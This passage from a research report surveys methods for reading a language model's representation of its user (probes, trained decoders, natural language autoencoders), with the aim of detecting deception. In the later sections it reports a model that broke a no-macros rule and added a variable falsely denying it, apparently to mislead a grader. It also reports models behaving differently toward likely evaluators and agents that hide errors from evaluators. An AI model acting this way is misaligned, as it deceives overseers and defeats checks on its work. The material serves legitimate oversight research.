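Levinstein and Herrmann raised a more basic objection in 2023. According to Schouten and colleagues, Levinstein and Herrmann repeated earlier experiments and found that truth probes failed on negated versions of the same statements. They also argued that a probe might pick up another property that correlates with truth in the training data, such as being widely believed. A widely believed claim is usually true, and the user usually believes it, so a probe that detects popularity could be mistaken for one that detects the system's view or the user's.

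Herrmann and Levinstein later proposed four criteria for belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* applied them to models' views of the world, and this report extends them below to a user model.

Accuracy requires the representation to be right in cases where the system could be expected to know the answer. For a user model, these are conversations in which the user makes the belief plain, since even an excellent system will misjudge someone who hides it. Kamdar's probe for users' beliefs did reasonably well on messages that made the belief plain.

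Coherence requires the probabilities of "the user believes $X$" and "the user does not believe $X$" to add up to one. The probabilities of "the user believes $X$" and "the user believes not-$X$" can add up to less, because a user with no view believes neither. A method like CCS, which pushes the probabilities of a claim and its negation to add up to one, would therefore attribute an opinion to a user who has none.

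Uniformity requires beliefs about different subjects to have the same kind of representation. The evidence for this is mixed. Kamdar's probe worked on facts that weren't in its training data, but the directions for different facts had little in common.

A system uses a representation only if the representation guides what the system does. Kamdar tried steering, which had no reliable effect, but Chen, Ying and colleagues removed most of Llama's sycophantic agreement by disabling a few of the early attention heads that carry the user's opinion, with little loss of accuracy on neutral questions. The same heads responded when the user described an answer without naming it, so they do more than copy a letter. But when a user only asked "Are you sure?", a different set of heads changed the answer. The early heads may therefore represent which answer the user has endorsed, but not the user's beliefs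 more generally.

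## Decoders that read a system's picture of its user

A probe detects only what its labels cover, such as whether the user is wealthy. A decoder can answer many questions in words, including some that researchers never labelled, which is useful because the contents of a user model are open-ended. The labels in the decoder's training data largely determine whether its answers describe the system's picture of the user or the decoder's own guess.

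Viegas (2024) raised a similar question about probes in a talk on chatbots' user models. When a user mentioned owning a Rolls-Royce, a probe on the chatbot's activations classified the user as wealthy. The probe might have detected the chatbot's estimate of the user, or only the kind of words the user chose. A decoder makes the problem worse, because it could recover the word "Rolls-Royce" from the activations and infer on its own that the user is wealthy.

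### Labels taken from behaviour

*Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, by Choi, Huang, Schwettmann and Steinhardt at Transluce, argues that a read-out shouldn't be judged against users' real attributes, because a model can misjudge its user. The researchers instead used revealed beliefs, which are inferred from how a system answers follow-up requests, not from what it says about the user when asked. For example, a user who mentions the Eiffel Tower and then asks for the exchange rate with the US dollar may get an answer in euros. If the user mentions Tokyo's Shibuya Crossing instead, the answer may assume that they are Japanese.

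To measure a revealed belief, the researchers take a conversation $x$ and add a follow-up request $z_i$, such as where to renew a driving licence. The model $M$ writes a reply $y_i$, and a second language model, GPT-4.1-mini, judges which value of the attribute the reply assumes, if any. Averaging the judge's probabilities $J$ over $k$ follow-ups gives

$$p(a \mid x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} J(a \mid z_i, y_i), \qquad y_i = M(x, z_i),$$

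and the revealed belief is the value $a$ with the highest probability. This is close in spirit to how Ward and colleagues define belief.

The training data, SynthSys, covers 80 attributes with 3 to 20 values each. Each example pairs a system prompt (the instructions a model receives before a conversation) with a user message. The system prompt reveals the attribute, for instance by mentioning that the user exercises a few times a month. The user then asks a question whose answer should depend on that attribute, such as how many calories to eat per day.

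Choi and colleagues kept an example only if the revealed belief matched the value in the system prompt and the judge gave that value a higher probability than it did when the system prompt was empty. The second condition removes replies that match only because of the model's default assumptions, such as that its users live in the United States. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 78,964 of 399,232 examples (about one in five) met both conditions.

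As a labeller, GPT-4.1-mini can still find an assumption in a reply that contains none. *Predictive Concept Decoders*, a later Transluce paper by Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), describes the filtered data as only noisily labelled. But judging what a reply assumes is easier than guessing what a user thinks, and the system's user model could have influenced the reply.

### What the filter leaves undecided

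The decoder starts as a copy of the Llama model it reads. Researchers insert Llama's activations into the decoder's input in place of a row of question marks, then add a question, such as how often the model thinks the user exercises. They train the decoder to give the right answer. Two stronger language models, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, wrote the questions and answers after checking again that Llama's reply showed the attribute.

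The decoder reads activations only from the user's message. Since the question about calories doesn't mention exercise, the decoder cannot find the answer in the words of that message. It has to use information that Llama's attention has carried over from the system prompt. This setup protects against a decoder that guesses from the message's text.

The protection is incomplete, however, because the value in the system prompt and the revealed belief match in every example that passed the filter. A decoder that reports Llama's estimate of the user therefore gets the same loss as one that reports the value in the system prompt. Only examples in which Llama ignored or misread the system prompt could distinguish the two decoders, and the filter removes those examples. The SmartVault labels had the same weakness. This is an inference from how the researchers built the data, not a result they report.

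Choi and colleagues also trained decoders without the filter, so that the labels recorded the value in the system prompt whether or not Llama had acted on it. These decoders generally read attributes no better than the originals, and their accuracy often fell as training went on. That would make sense if labels based on behaviour steer a decoder towards the model's own estimate. But the filter also removes badly written examples, as they point out, so the original decoders' advantage may have come from cleaner data.

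### Agreeing with the model when the model is wrong

A better way to separate the model's estimate from the user's real attributes is to find conversations in which the two differ. PRISM is a collection of real chatbot conversations whose participants also answered a survey about themselves. To find Llama's revealed belief about a participant's gender, Choi and colleagues asked it at the end of the conversation to write a Wikipedia-style summary box about the user and, separately, the user's obituary. They kept the conversations in which both replies implied the same gender, whether or not it was correct.

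On these conversations, the decoder for the 8-billion-parameter Llama matched users' stated gender 61% of the time, compared with 56% for asking Llama directly. The decoder matched Llama's revealed belief 73% of the time, more often than a linear probe trained on users' stated gender, even though the probe was trained on PRISM and the decoder was not.

The gap between 61% and 73% says something about the cases where Llama was wrong. Suppose that both figures come from the same conversations and that there are only two possible answers. Let $d$ be the share of conversations in which the stated gender and the revealed belief differ, and let $r$ be the share of those in which the decoder agrees with the revealed belief. In the remaining conversations, the decoder is right about both or wrong about both, so

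$$0.73 - 0.61 = d\,r - d\,(1 - r) = d\,(2r - 1).$$

The decoder's answers matched 70% of Llama's mistakes if Llama misjudged 30% of the users, and 80% if it misjudged 20%.

A faithful read-out would behave like this, but so might a decoder that did its own guessing. The decoder began as a copy of Llama and presumably shares its stereotypes. If it recovered the gist of a conversation from the activations and then guessed the user's gender itself, it would tend to repeat Llama's mistakes without having read Llama's estimate. One way to check would be to train another copy of Llama on the same questions, give it the text of the conversation instead of the activations, and see how much worse it did than the decoder.

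Asking Llama directly is a rough version of that check, because the model has the full text. The decoder's small lead is therefore encouraging. But models often avoid commenting on a user's gender, so part of the lead may come from the decoder answering when the model doesn't. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama, the decoder matched users' stated gender 47% of the time, compared with 26% when the researchers asked the model an open question and 6% when they offered it a choice of answers. Random guessing would beat 6%, so the model was presumably avoiding a guess. Direct questions are therefore a poor guide to its user model and a weak baseline for the decoder.

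The revealed beliefs can also be biased by the follow-up request. When the researchers asked Llama to write a story about the user, the main character was almost always a woman, whoever the user was. They found no follow-up requests free of such bias for the larger Llama, or for any attribute other than gender. The 73% figure therefore covers only gender, in one small model, with two follow-up requests.

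### When the decoder's answer changes and the behaviour does not

If the decoder reads a representation that Llama uses, changing that representation should change Llama's behaviour as well as the decoder's answer. Choi and colleagues tested this on two decoder designs. One feeds activations from a single middle layer of Llama into the bottom of the decoder. The other feeds activations from every layer of Llama into the corresponding layer of the decoder. Neither was clearly better at reading users' attributes.

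The researchers then used gradients to adjust Llama's activations in 20 small steps until the decoder gave a different answer, such as "male" instead of "female". They put the adjusted activations back into Llama and measured how likely it was to write "male" in the user's summary box. With the all-layer decoder, Llama's behaviour gradually changed to match the decoder's answer. With the single-layer decoder, the answer changed in much the same way but the behaviour changed far less. A third design, which read what each layer supplies to attention, also failed to control Llama's behaviour, although it read attributes well.

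A user model is, by definition, something that affects how the system treats its user. After the edits, the single-layer decoder's answer no longer described anything that had this effect. A deception test that relied on this decoder could indicate that the user had stopped believing a false claim while the system went on exploiting the belief. The usual accuracy scores would not have revealed the problem, because the single-layer decoder scored about as well as the all-layer one. A developer who trained a system so that the decoder gave reassuring answers would risk the same outcome, because training would apply the same kind of pressure as the gradient steps.

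The result does not prove that the single-layer decoder reads the wrong thing in ordinary conversations. Gradient steps can find small, unnatural changes that fool almost any neural network. An edit to one layer may also have little effect if other layers still carry the original information.

A second kind of edit supports this more charitable reading. Choi and colleagues traced which neurons influenced Llama's answer when a user's description suggested a country, such as a user who couldn't start the day without kimchi stew. They found 14 neurons for France, 26 for India and 8 for South Korea. Turning up a country's neurons made Llama more likely to name that country in the summary box, and the decoders' answers tracked the change reasonably closely, although no decoder had seen such edits in training. The single-layer design did as well as the all-layer one on these edits. The researchers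 chose these edits for their effect on Llama, whereas they had computed the gradient steps from the decoder.

Changing the training data also affected reading and control differently. Decoders trained on an older, general-purpose dataset did about as well on PRISM as those trained on SynthSys, and almost perfectly on short self-descriptions that hint at a trait, but they were much worse at controlling Llama's behaviour. Transluce has released trained decoders of both the single-layer and all-layer designs, so other researchers can repeat these comparisons.

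A decoder that passes every test of reading and control still may not have found the model's one true representation of the user. Choi and colleagues acknowledge this and add that a single true representation may not be well defined. For judging deception, a read-out might be enough if it predicts how the system will treat the user under many different changes.

### A model that supplies its own labels

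Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, took their labels from what the model says about the user when asked. Their method has four steps:

1. After each conversation, the researchers ask the model multiple-choice questions about the user and record the probability it gives each option.
2. One copy of the model, the teacher, reads only the conversation. A trained matrix compresses its activations at the last token into 128 numbers.
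3. Another copy, the student, reads only the question about the user. A second trained matrix adds the 128 numbers to its activations.
4. Training adjusts the two matrices, and nothing else, until the student's answers match the recorded ones.

In symbols, let $h_T$ be the teacher's activations and $h_S$ the student's. The matrix $A$ produces the user vector $v$, and $B$ writes it into the student:

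$$v = A\,h_T, \qquad \tilde{h}_S = h_S + B\,v.$$

The loss measures how far the student's answers are from the recorded probabilities. The student never sees the conversation, so everything it learns about the user has to pass through the 128 numbers. Holmov and colleagues used about 58,000 real conversations and adversarial prompts, three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and 13 attributes, including income, emotional state and trust in AI.

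They compared this with the common practice of training probes on users who state the attribute outright, for example by saying that they don't have much money. Scores are macro-F1, which counts rare and common values equally and is 1 for a perfect probe. For Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on explicit statements scored 0.99 on new examples of the same kind, but their score fell to 0.43 on natural conversations, where chance is 0.34. Probes trained on the model's own answers about natural conversations scored 0.70 on natural conversations and 0.72 on the explicit statements.

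We would expect the drop from 0.99 to 0.43 if the first probes had learned to recognise a kind of sentence, as in the Rolls-Royce example. But the labels changed along with the conversations. For explicit statements, the correct answer is what the user said, while for natural conversations it is the model's own multiple-choice answer. Some of the drop may therefore come from the change in labels.

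Other evidence is more favourable to training on explicit statements. *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues* (2025) trained probes on 2,500 synthetic dialogues in which users disclosed their gender, race and class, and reported that such representations also arise when the cues are indirect. Choi and colleagues trained decoders on system prompts that often stated the attribute, and these worked better on other kinds of conversation than linear probes trained on the same data. Explicit training examples may be less of a problem when they are varied and the read-out can use more than one token.

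Holmov and colleagues also tested whether changing the user vector could change the model's answers. For each pair of values, such as low and high income, they computed the average difference between the vectors for the two groups of users. They added this difference to the model's activations, at the strength that worked best for each method, and counted how often the model's multiple-choice answer flipped to the new value.

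| Answers flipped | Using the user vector | Using the original activations | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78% | 21% | 13% |
| Qwen3-8B | 51% | 38% | 27% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 44% | 21% | 15% |

The advantage is real, but it comes partly from the fact that the matrix $B$ was trained to change answers to questions like these and the original activations were not. Changing the model's answers to questions about the user also doesn't guarantee a change in how it treats the user. The researchers do give a few examples in which the edit also changed a story's main character or a film recommendation, which is closer to the behaviour that a revealed belief depends on.

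The edits were also imprecise. When the researchers changed one attribute in Llama, its answers about the other 12 flipped 37% of the time on average. Some of this leakage is understandable, since a model may reasonably connect income with education. But it could also mean that the vector contains evidence about the user rather than conclusions. The student is a complete language model, so if the 128 numbers encoded the fact that the user had asked about cheap flights, the student could infer a low income itself. Changing that evidence would then affect many attributes at once. Such leakage would be especially harmful in a test for deception, because editing the system's representation of what the user believes about a fact might also change the system's own view of it.

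The most important limitation comes from the labels, because Belief Self-Distillation teaches the student to repeat the model's answers, including any that misrepresent how the model treats its user. Holmov and colleagues reduced the simplest distortions by rotating the options and varying the wording, but they acknowledge that the beliefs they extract may still depend on how they ask. Depending on the model, 72% to 78% of individual answers matched the majority answer for the same conversation. The larger Llama's 6% on users' gender shows how far off multiple-choice answers can be in another model.

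Questions about false beliefs would probably make this worse. In the tests by Nguyen and Salim, Llama 3.1 8B was right about users' false beliefs only 59% of the time. If someone used Belief Self-Distillation to find out what users believe, around four in ten labels could be wrong when the user is mistaken. That is close to the one half at which the own-view read-out overtook the faithful one in the earlier worked example. A read-out that copied the model's answers, including its mistakes, would beat both.

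### Descriptions trained by reconstruction

A decoder can also learn without any labels about users. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained pairs of language models at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude. The first model, the verbaliser, receives a single activation vector $h$ and describes it in words. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to rebuild the vector. Both improve as the rebuilt vector $\hat{h}$ gets closer to the original. The researchers measure success by the share of variance explained, where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation:

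$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \hat{h}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar{h}\|^2}.$$

This objective doesn't require the description to be true or even readable, so the researchers first trained both models on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. To get these summaries, they showed Claude passages of text and asked what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The verbaliser therefore did start from labels, which were one AI model's guesses about another based only on the text, much like those a labeller simulator would make. After this training, the pair explained 30% to 40% of the variance. Further training on reconstruction alone raised this to between 60% and 80%, so the later descriptions contain information about the activations that the summaries did not teach the verbaliser to include.

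One result is hard to explain as a guess from the text. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case it replied in Russian to a message that mentioned vodka. The verbaliser's descriptions referred to a Russian-speaking user well before the reply, and even before the word "vodka". When the researchers changed the drink to champagne, the model still answered in Russian. Across five conversations, each involving a different language, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language the model was about to use and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages.

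The researchers suspected faulty training data and found examples that paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in its original language. An ordinary reader of the message would have had little reason to think the user was Russian, so the descriptions seem to have revealed the model's own mistaken estimate.

Other tests are less informative about this. The descriptions became better at identifying users' gender and occupation during training, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that a language model with the full text would probably do well on all of their tests of this kind. They also warn that the verbaliser might infer things that the activation doesn't contain. They think this is less likely than when the original model is asked a follow-up question, because the verbaliser sees one activation and not the whole conversation.

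The verbaliser could also draw on its own weights. In another experiment, researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit flaws in reward models, using documents about an invented academic study of those flaws. The verbaliser sometimes named the study, although its own training text never mentioned it. But the verbaliser had started as a copy of the altered model, so it had inherited what that model had learned about the study. A decoder that starts as a copy of the system may also share what the system has learned about users, as the Llama decoder probably does.

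The descriptions also contain many false claims about the text, and the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. Broad themes are more reliable than details, and a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs at several neighbouring tokens. Deleting a true claim from a description usually damages the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference is too noisy to determine whether a particular claim is true.

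An investigator can conclude little from a claim's absence from a description. The best descriptions leave at least a fifth of the variance unexplained, and a system's estimate of what one user believes about one fact may account for so little of it that the verbaliser would lose almost nothing by leaving the estimate out. An investigator could ask a decoder about that belief specifically, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give unprompted descriptions more weight because a question can suggest its own answer. When they trained verbalisers to answer questions, rewording a question shifted the scores by as much as 10%, and some answers were confident but made up.

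### Behaviour that changes with the user

A user can affect what a system does without the system mentioning it, so reading its stated reasoning can't adequately replace these tools. In *User awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet models the names, email addresses and occupations of 280 people. A quarter were well-known figures in AI, and the others were ordinary people, celebrities from other fields, or invented employees of the same AI organisations. The tasks had nothing to do with who the user was. In one, Claude chose what to do in an ethical dilemma and then estimated how likely it was to act that way in reality.

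On average, Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident with well-known AI figures than with ordinary people. The drop was much larger for some individuals. Claude's confidence fell by 5 points with Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, nearly eight standard deviations outside the range for ordinary users. Claude also gave slightly lower marks when a well-known AI figure asked it to grade an answer.

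A language model that searched Claude's reasoning found explicit mentions of a recognisable user in only 118 of 14,066 trials (0.84%). For Sonnet, the researchers saw only summaries of the reasoning, so the full text may have contained more mentions. But the pattern of lower confidence persisted when they turned reasoning off, which suggests that some of the effect does not depend on written reasoning.

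Zhong and colleagues then compared Askell with four control identities on 24 models from six families. Twenty-two of the models were less confident with Askell than with ordinary users, and the difference was statistically significant for 16. Older models often mentioned the user. GLM-4.6 did so in 64% of its reasoning and Claude Opus 4.5 in 30%, while the latest Claude and GPT models did so in less than 3%. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception among recent models, at 63%.

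This study measured behaviour, not activations, so it doesn't show what the models represented about these users. The models may have reacted to the person, or to the chance that a message from an AI safety researcher was a test. A decoder could help distinguish these possibilities if its labels did not come from the models' own explanations of their behaviour.

### From traits to false beliefs

Most of these tools read traits, while a test for deception must detect whether the system represents the user as holding a particular false belief. *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* formally defines attributes in a way that allows for knowledge of a particular fact, but its main results concern gender, country, occupation and similar characteristics. The 13 attributes in Belief Self-Distillation include whether the user wants the truth or only confirmation, which is still a general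 disposition. The earlier probe for simulated users' beliefs came closer to detecting specific beliefs, but steering with it had no reliable effect.

Traits are easier to decode than beliefs in one respect. The user's gender is rarely also a fact about the subject under discussion, so the system usually has no view of its own that a decoder could mistake for it. But a decoder meant to read whether the user believes that honey goes bad may instead read the system's own view of honey. Accuracy on traits is therefore no evidence that a decoder avoids own-view errors.

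Natural language autoencoders have come closest to showing that a model intends someone to hold a false belief. During an audit of Claude Mythos Preview, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined a case where the model was told to complete a task without macros, a kind of scripted shortcut. It used one anyway and added a variable stating that it had not. The autoencoder's descriptions of the model's activations referred to someone who would grade the work and presented the variable as a way to mislead that person. The model's output mentioned neither the grader nor an intent to mislead.

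The timing of such descriptions can also matter. In another case, Claude Opus 4.6 had worked out that a sum came to 491, but a calculation tool the researchers had rigged returned 492. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions referred to deception only at the token where Claude gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. A second method, which traced the influences on the answer, confirmed that Claude had relied on its own earlier calculation. The researchers could not check the descriptions in either case against a known belief about the other person.

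Revealed beliefs supply such checks for traits but may not work for deception. Suppose the customer from the earlier example still thinks the sale runs until Sunday and asks the shop's assistant to help her plan a Saturday visit. An honest assistant that believes the sale ends on Friday would correct her, and a judge could infer that it represented her as mistaken. A deceptive assistant with the same belief would help her plan the visit, but an assistant that sincerely believed the sale ended on Sunday would do the same, and the judge could not tell these two apart. If researchers kept only the conversations in which replies clearly revealed that the user was mistaken, they would train the decoder mostly on honest corrections. A request from someone else, such as a manager asking what the customer currently thinks, might reveal the difference, as long as the assistant was not also deceiving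 the manager.

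## Remedies that change the labels or the training cases

When a mistaken rule fits the training data as well as the right one, the obvious response is to change the data so that the mistaken rule scores worse. Christiano and colleagues considered three ways of doing this for the SmartVault and found a counterexample to each. Their proposals fare differently when the question is about a user, mainly because a user, unlike the diamond in the vault, can answer questions.

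### Better-informed labellers

One proposal is to let a trusted person operate the vault and try to fool other people watching. The operator, rather than the observers, then supplies the labels. Suppose people could think of a hundred weaknesses in the camera's software. The operator considers a few and exploits one. An observer considers a few others, finds no sign of them, and concludes that nothing happened. A reporter that simulates the observer now gives the wrong answer and loses points.

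The counterexample is a reporter that reasons in human terms but more thoroughly than any one person. It checks all hundred weaknesses, catches the operator's trick and gets a perfect score. It would still miss an attack based on physics that nobody understands, such as corrupting the computer's memory through a quirk of its transistors.

In a conversation, the user is the natural counterpart of the operator because she knows things about her own mind that a reader of the transcript does not. In the earlier example, the customer privately expected the sale to end on Saturday, while the labeller concluded that she had no view. Using her own answer as the label penalizes a read-out that copies the labeller. But a more thorough reasoner causes trouble sooner here than in the vault example. It might correctly infer from her questions that she expects Saturday, when the read-out should return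 the system's estimate, which was Sunday.

Another proposal gives the labellers AI assistants, so that they can learn enough to label cases that no unaided person could. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that the assistants are honest and competent, but object that gradient descent may find useful patterns with far less compute than any process that produces explanations people can follow. For example, a model that could explain why a protein folds as it does might take much more compute to train than a more powerful version of AlphaFold that only predicted the protein's shape. If there is only enough compute for the labellers to understand part of what the system knows, a reporter can still simulate the assisted labellers.

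This objection also applies to users, since a system trained on millions of conversations may respond to phrases whose significance nobody can explain. It is weaker here, because researchers can check a prediction about a customer by asking her, even if they don't understand how the system made it. A more immediate worry is that the assistants would be language models, which are prone to the labelling mistakes that favour an own-view read-out.

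The most ambitious proposal is to search for the change to the labeller's Bayes net that would best predict the videos, and have the labeller adopt it. But the best net may contain no node for the diamond, in which case the labeller can no longer say where the diamond is. Christiano and colleagues mention that a version of this problem could arise with people, since an AI might make long-term predictions from alien principles of sociology that never refer to any individual's beliefs. A chat assistant might similarly predict which reply will satisfy a customer without representing when she thinks the sale ends. Labels from the customer would then train the read-out to report a belief that the system had never attributed to her.

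### Asking the user

Researchers can ask a user what she believes, pay her for accurate answers, or tell her a fact she was missing and ask again. Claims about how well this would work for training a read-out rest on inference, not experiment.

Payment helps with politeness. A programmer who is embarrassed to admit confusion has less reason to hide it if a wrong answer costs money. Suppose she states a probability $r$ that her function works. The researchers know whether it does, and pay her $1-(1-r)^2$ if it works and $1-r^2$ if it doesn't. If her real confidence is $p$, her average payment is

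$$p\left[1-(1-r)^2\right] + (1-p)\left[1-r^2\right] = 1 - p(1-p) - (r-p)^2,$$

which is highest when $r = p$. She therefore earns most on average by stating her real confidence. The method works only for facts that the researchers can check. It also gives her a reason to test the function before answering, which could change the belief they wanted to record.

Telling a user the missing fact shows whether it mattered. If the customer plans to shop on Saturday but changes her plan when told that the sale ends earlier, she had presumably been relying on a false belief. Researchers should record her first answer before telling her, since people may later claim they had suspected the truth. They could also tell only a randomly chosen half of the users and compare what the two groups do, to measure how the information changes behaviour on average.

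All these methods label the user's actual belief rather than the system's estimate of it, and the two differ whenever the system has misread the user. Suppose an assistant is right about the beliefs of 900 users out of 1,000. A faithful read-out of its estimates then matches the users' own answers 90% of the time. If nothing in the activations distinguishes the 100 wrong estimates from the rest, no read-out can reliably do better.

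But suppose 40 of the 100 are parents whom the assistant has mistaken for nurses because they used medical terms, and the activations also contain signs that they are parents. A read-out that learned to undo this mistake would score 94%. It would report that a parent doesn't know about the warning on a painkiller, although the assistant had acted as if she did. Correct labels from users can therefore train a read-out to report something other than the system's estimate if the system's mistakes follow a pattern the read-out can learn.

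### Balanced cases

Telling only some users a fact also produces conversations in which users hold different beliefs about it. Kamdar did this with simulated users. In a fully balanced set with two possible answers, half the users are right and half are wrong, whether the claim is true or false.

The earlier example of 1,000 conversations shows what balancing can do. The system's own view differed from its estimate of the user's belief in 50 of them, or 5%. Call this share $D$, and let $m$ be the fraction of these disagreements in which the labellers wrongly credit the user with the system's view. If they make no other mistakes, the faithful read-out's lead over the own-view read-out is

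$$(1 - 2m)\,D.$$

| Labels wrong in these disagreements | Faithful and own-view scores, $D$ = 5% | Faithful and own-view scores, $D$ = 50% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% and 95% | 100% and 50% |
| 20% | 99% and 96% | 90% and 60% |
| 60% | 97% and 98% | 70% and 80% |

With correct labels, balancing increases the faithful read-out's lead from 5 points to 50, and the own-view read-out scores only 50%. But balancing cannot change which read-out scores higher, so if the labellers are wrong in 60% of the disagreements, it increases the own-view read-out's lead from 1 point to 10. Balanced cases therefore need labels that do not depend on a reader's guess, such as the belief assigned to a simulated user or a real user's own answer.

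Strictly, users' beliefs have to vary independently of the system's view, which may differ from the truth. Suppose a system wrongly believes that honey goes bad. If every user who is right about honey is labelled as right, a read-out of the system's view scores lower, but the researchers will misjudge how balanced their data is. They could first ask the system about each claim in a neutral conversation, although a confident user may later change the system's view.

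Balancing does not penalise the labeller simulator, a read-out that predicts the labeller's conclusion. A careful labeller will notice when the transcript makes it clear that the user is mistaken, so the read-out will still match the labels however many of the users are mistaken.

### Cases where the system and the labeller disagree

Training penalises a read-out that simulates the labeller only if some cases give the system information about the user that the labeller lacks. Suppose a shop's AI assistant has a note from last week saying that a customer repeated her sister's claim that the sale runs until Sunday. A labeller who sees only today's transcript concludes that she has no view on when the sale ends. If the label comes instead from the researcher who wrote the note, a read-out that predicts the labeller's conclusion is wrong. The hidden system prompts that Transluce used to train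 its decoders work in a similar way. A read-out could still pass by recovering the note from the activations and inferring the customer's view from it, rather than reading the system's model of her.

Cases in which the system has misread the user can expose a read-out that gives a human's answer instead of the system's estimate, provided that the label records the system's mistaken estimate. Revealed beliefs could supply such labels for some traits. Researchers could also plant a mistake, for instance by training a system to treat anyone who mentions night shifts as a nurse. They could check from its replies that it treated a baker who mentioned night shifts as a nurse. Neither the baker nor a sensible labeller would agree, so a read-out that gave "nurse" would be reporting the system's estimate.

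This suggestion has two weaknesses. A read-out trained on such cases might learn only the rule about night shifts, so researchers would need to keep some planted mistakes for testing only. A decoder that began as a copy of the altered system would also share its mistakes.

The table shows which read-outs lose points when the label records the system's estimate and there are only two possible answers.

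| Training case | Own-view read-out | Labeller simulator | Read-out of the user's actual belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| User plainly right | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| User plainly mistaken | Loses points | Passes | Passes |
| Only the system has evidence that the user is mistaken | Loses points | Usually loses points | Passes |
| System wrongly thinks the user is mistaken | Loses points | Loses points unless the labeller makes the same mistake | Loses points |

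### Why successful deception is hard to label

A deceived customer can report what she believes, but she doesn't know that it is false. When researchers ask her when the sale ends, she sincerely answers "Sunday", which is a good label for her belief. But the researchers have to know which question to ask, and they have no reason to ask it if the deception has succeeded.

Labellers who read the transcript have a different problem, which depends on whether they have also fallen for the lie. A labeller who has will probably get the customer's belief right but give the wrong label for the system's view. A labeller who knows the truth can avoid that mistake, but may assume that a customer who seems content knows the truth as well. Researchers will also tend to find the clumsier deceptions, since someone has to notice a deception before anyone can label it.

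Researchers could instead recruit consenting volunteers, instruct a system to mislead some of them, ask the volunteers what they believe, and then tell them the truth. This would provide labels for false beliefs that the system was trying to cause. But a system following such instructions may represent the situation differently from one that deceives people unprompted. A read-out would also have to generalise from staged lies to lies that people cannot detect. Christiano and colleagues found no data that guaranteed this kind of generalisation from easy cases to hard ones.

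### Correcting for what an evaluator missed

Researchers may be able to use flawed feedback if they know what the evaluator believed. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies feedback from people who see only part of what an AI agent does. In one example, an agent installs software and the evaluator sees only a log. The agent can suppress error messages, so a log without any might mean that an installation failed or that the agent never tried it. An evaluator who usually assumes the agent never tried will prefer this log to one with an error message, so training rewards the agent for hiding its failures.

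Let $G(s)$ be the true value of a sequence of events $s$, and let $B(s' \mid o)$ be the probability that the evaluator gives to sequence $s'$ after observing $o$. If events fully determine what the evaluator observes, ordinary training on this feedback learns to maximise

$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid o)\, G(s'),$$

which is how good the events look to the evaluator. Lang and colleagues compared a policy that is best by this measure but not in reality with one that is best in reality but not by this measure. They proved that the policy favoured by feedback must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. Deceptive inflation means that it looks better partly by making the evaluator overestimate its results more. Overjustification means that it reduces underestimation but achieves less of real value. They compare this to a doctoral student who spends a whole meeting describing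 last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next steps.

Researchers who know $B$ can look for values that would explain the evaluator's choices without assuming that the evaluator saw everything. In four small simulated tests, this approach produced the best policy three times and the ordinary method never did, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck. The fourth test failed because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so researchers cannot infer from feedback on the log how much the evaluator objects to suppressing them. Lang and colleagues also proved that, when the feedback contains enough information, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values.

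Nobody forms a probability for every sequence of events that might have happened. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, instead describe what people believe through features, such as whether a piece of code is valid. Let $f$ list the features that the code really has, $b$ the features that the evaluator believes it has, and $r$ the value she places on each. Her score and the score that the code deserves are

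$$\text{given} = b \cdot r, \qquad \text{deserved} = f \cdot r.$$

Researchers who know $b$ and her scores can look for values of $r$ that fit. Adding $r'$ to $r$ doesn't change her scores if $b \cdot r' = 0$ for every example, but it changes the deserved score of any code for which $f \cdot r'$ is not zero. Lang and Forré prove that this remaining ambiguity disappears if every possible $f$ is a weighted sum of the $b$'s from the examples.

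The main illustration describes code by whether it has a vulnerability, has a syntax error, is simple and is valid. An evaluator sees that a block of code is valid but misses its vulnerability. The block's actual features are $f = (1,0,0,1)$, but she believes they are $b = (0,0,0,1)$. If she never notices a vulnerability in the examples, her scores are consistent with either a positive or a negative value for vulnerabilities. Adding a block in which she does notice one can show which is correct.

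Suppose, with invented scores, that she gives 5 to the block whose vulnerability she missed and −3 to a similar block whose vulnerability she noticed. The difference shows that she values a vulnerability at −8, so the first block should also get −3. The researchers can correct her score even though she never notices her mistake, but they must know that the block has a vulnerability and that she missed it.

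Lang and Forré relax this requirement by proving that a richer model of her beliefs can take the place of the true one. It must be able to express everything that the true model can, and her feedback must leave no ambiguity in it. They suggest building it from an AI system's own activations:

1. Give the system what the evaluator saw, in a way intended to make its activations reflect what she would believe. This could involve a prompt to think like a human evaluator, or an earlier and less capable version of the system.
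2. Train a linear probe on those activations to predict her scores.
3. Apply the same probe to the system's ordinary activations on the full record of what happened, and treat its output as the deserved score.

This requires a linear translation from the activations to the evaluator's features that is accurate for both what happened and what she believes. Lang and Forré did not test the proposal. They call matching her beliefs its most speculative part, because a prompt might make a system sound like a person without changing its internal representations.

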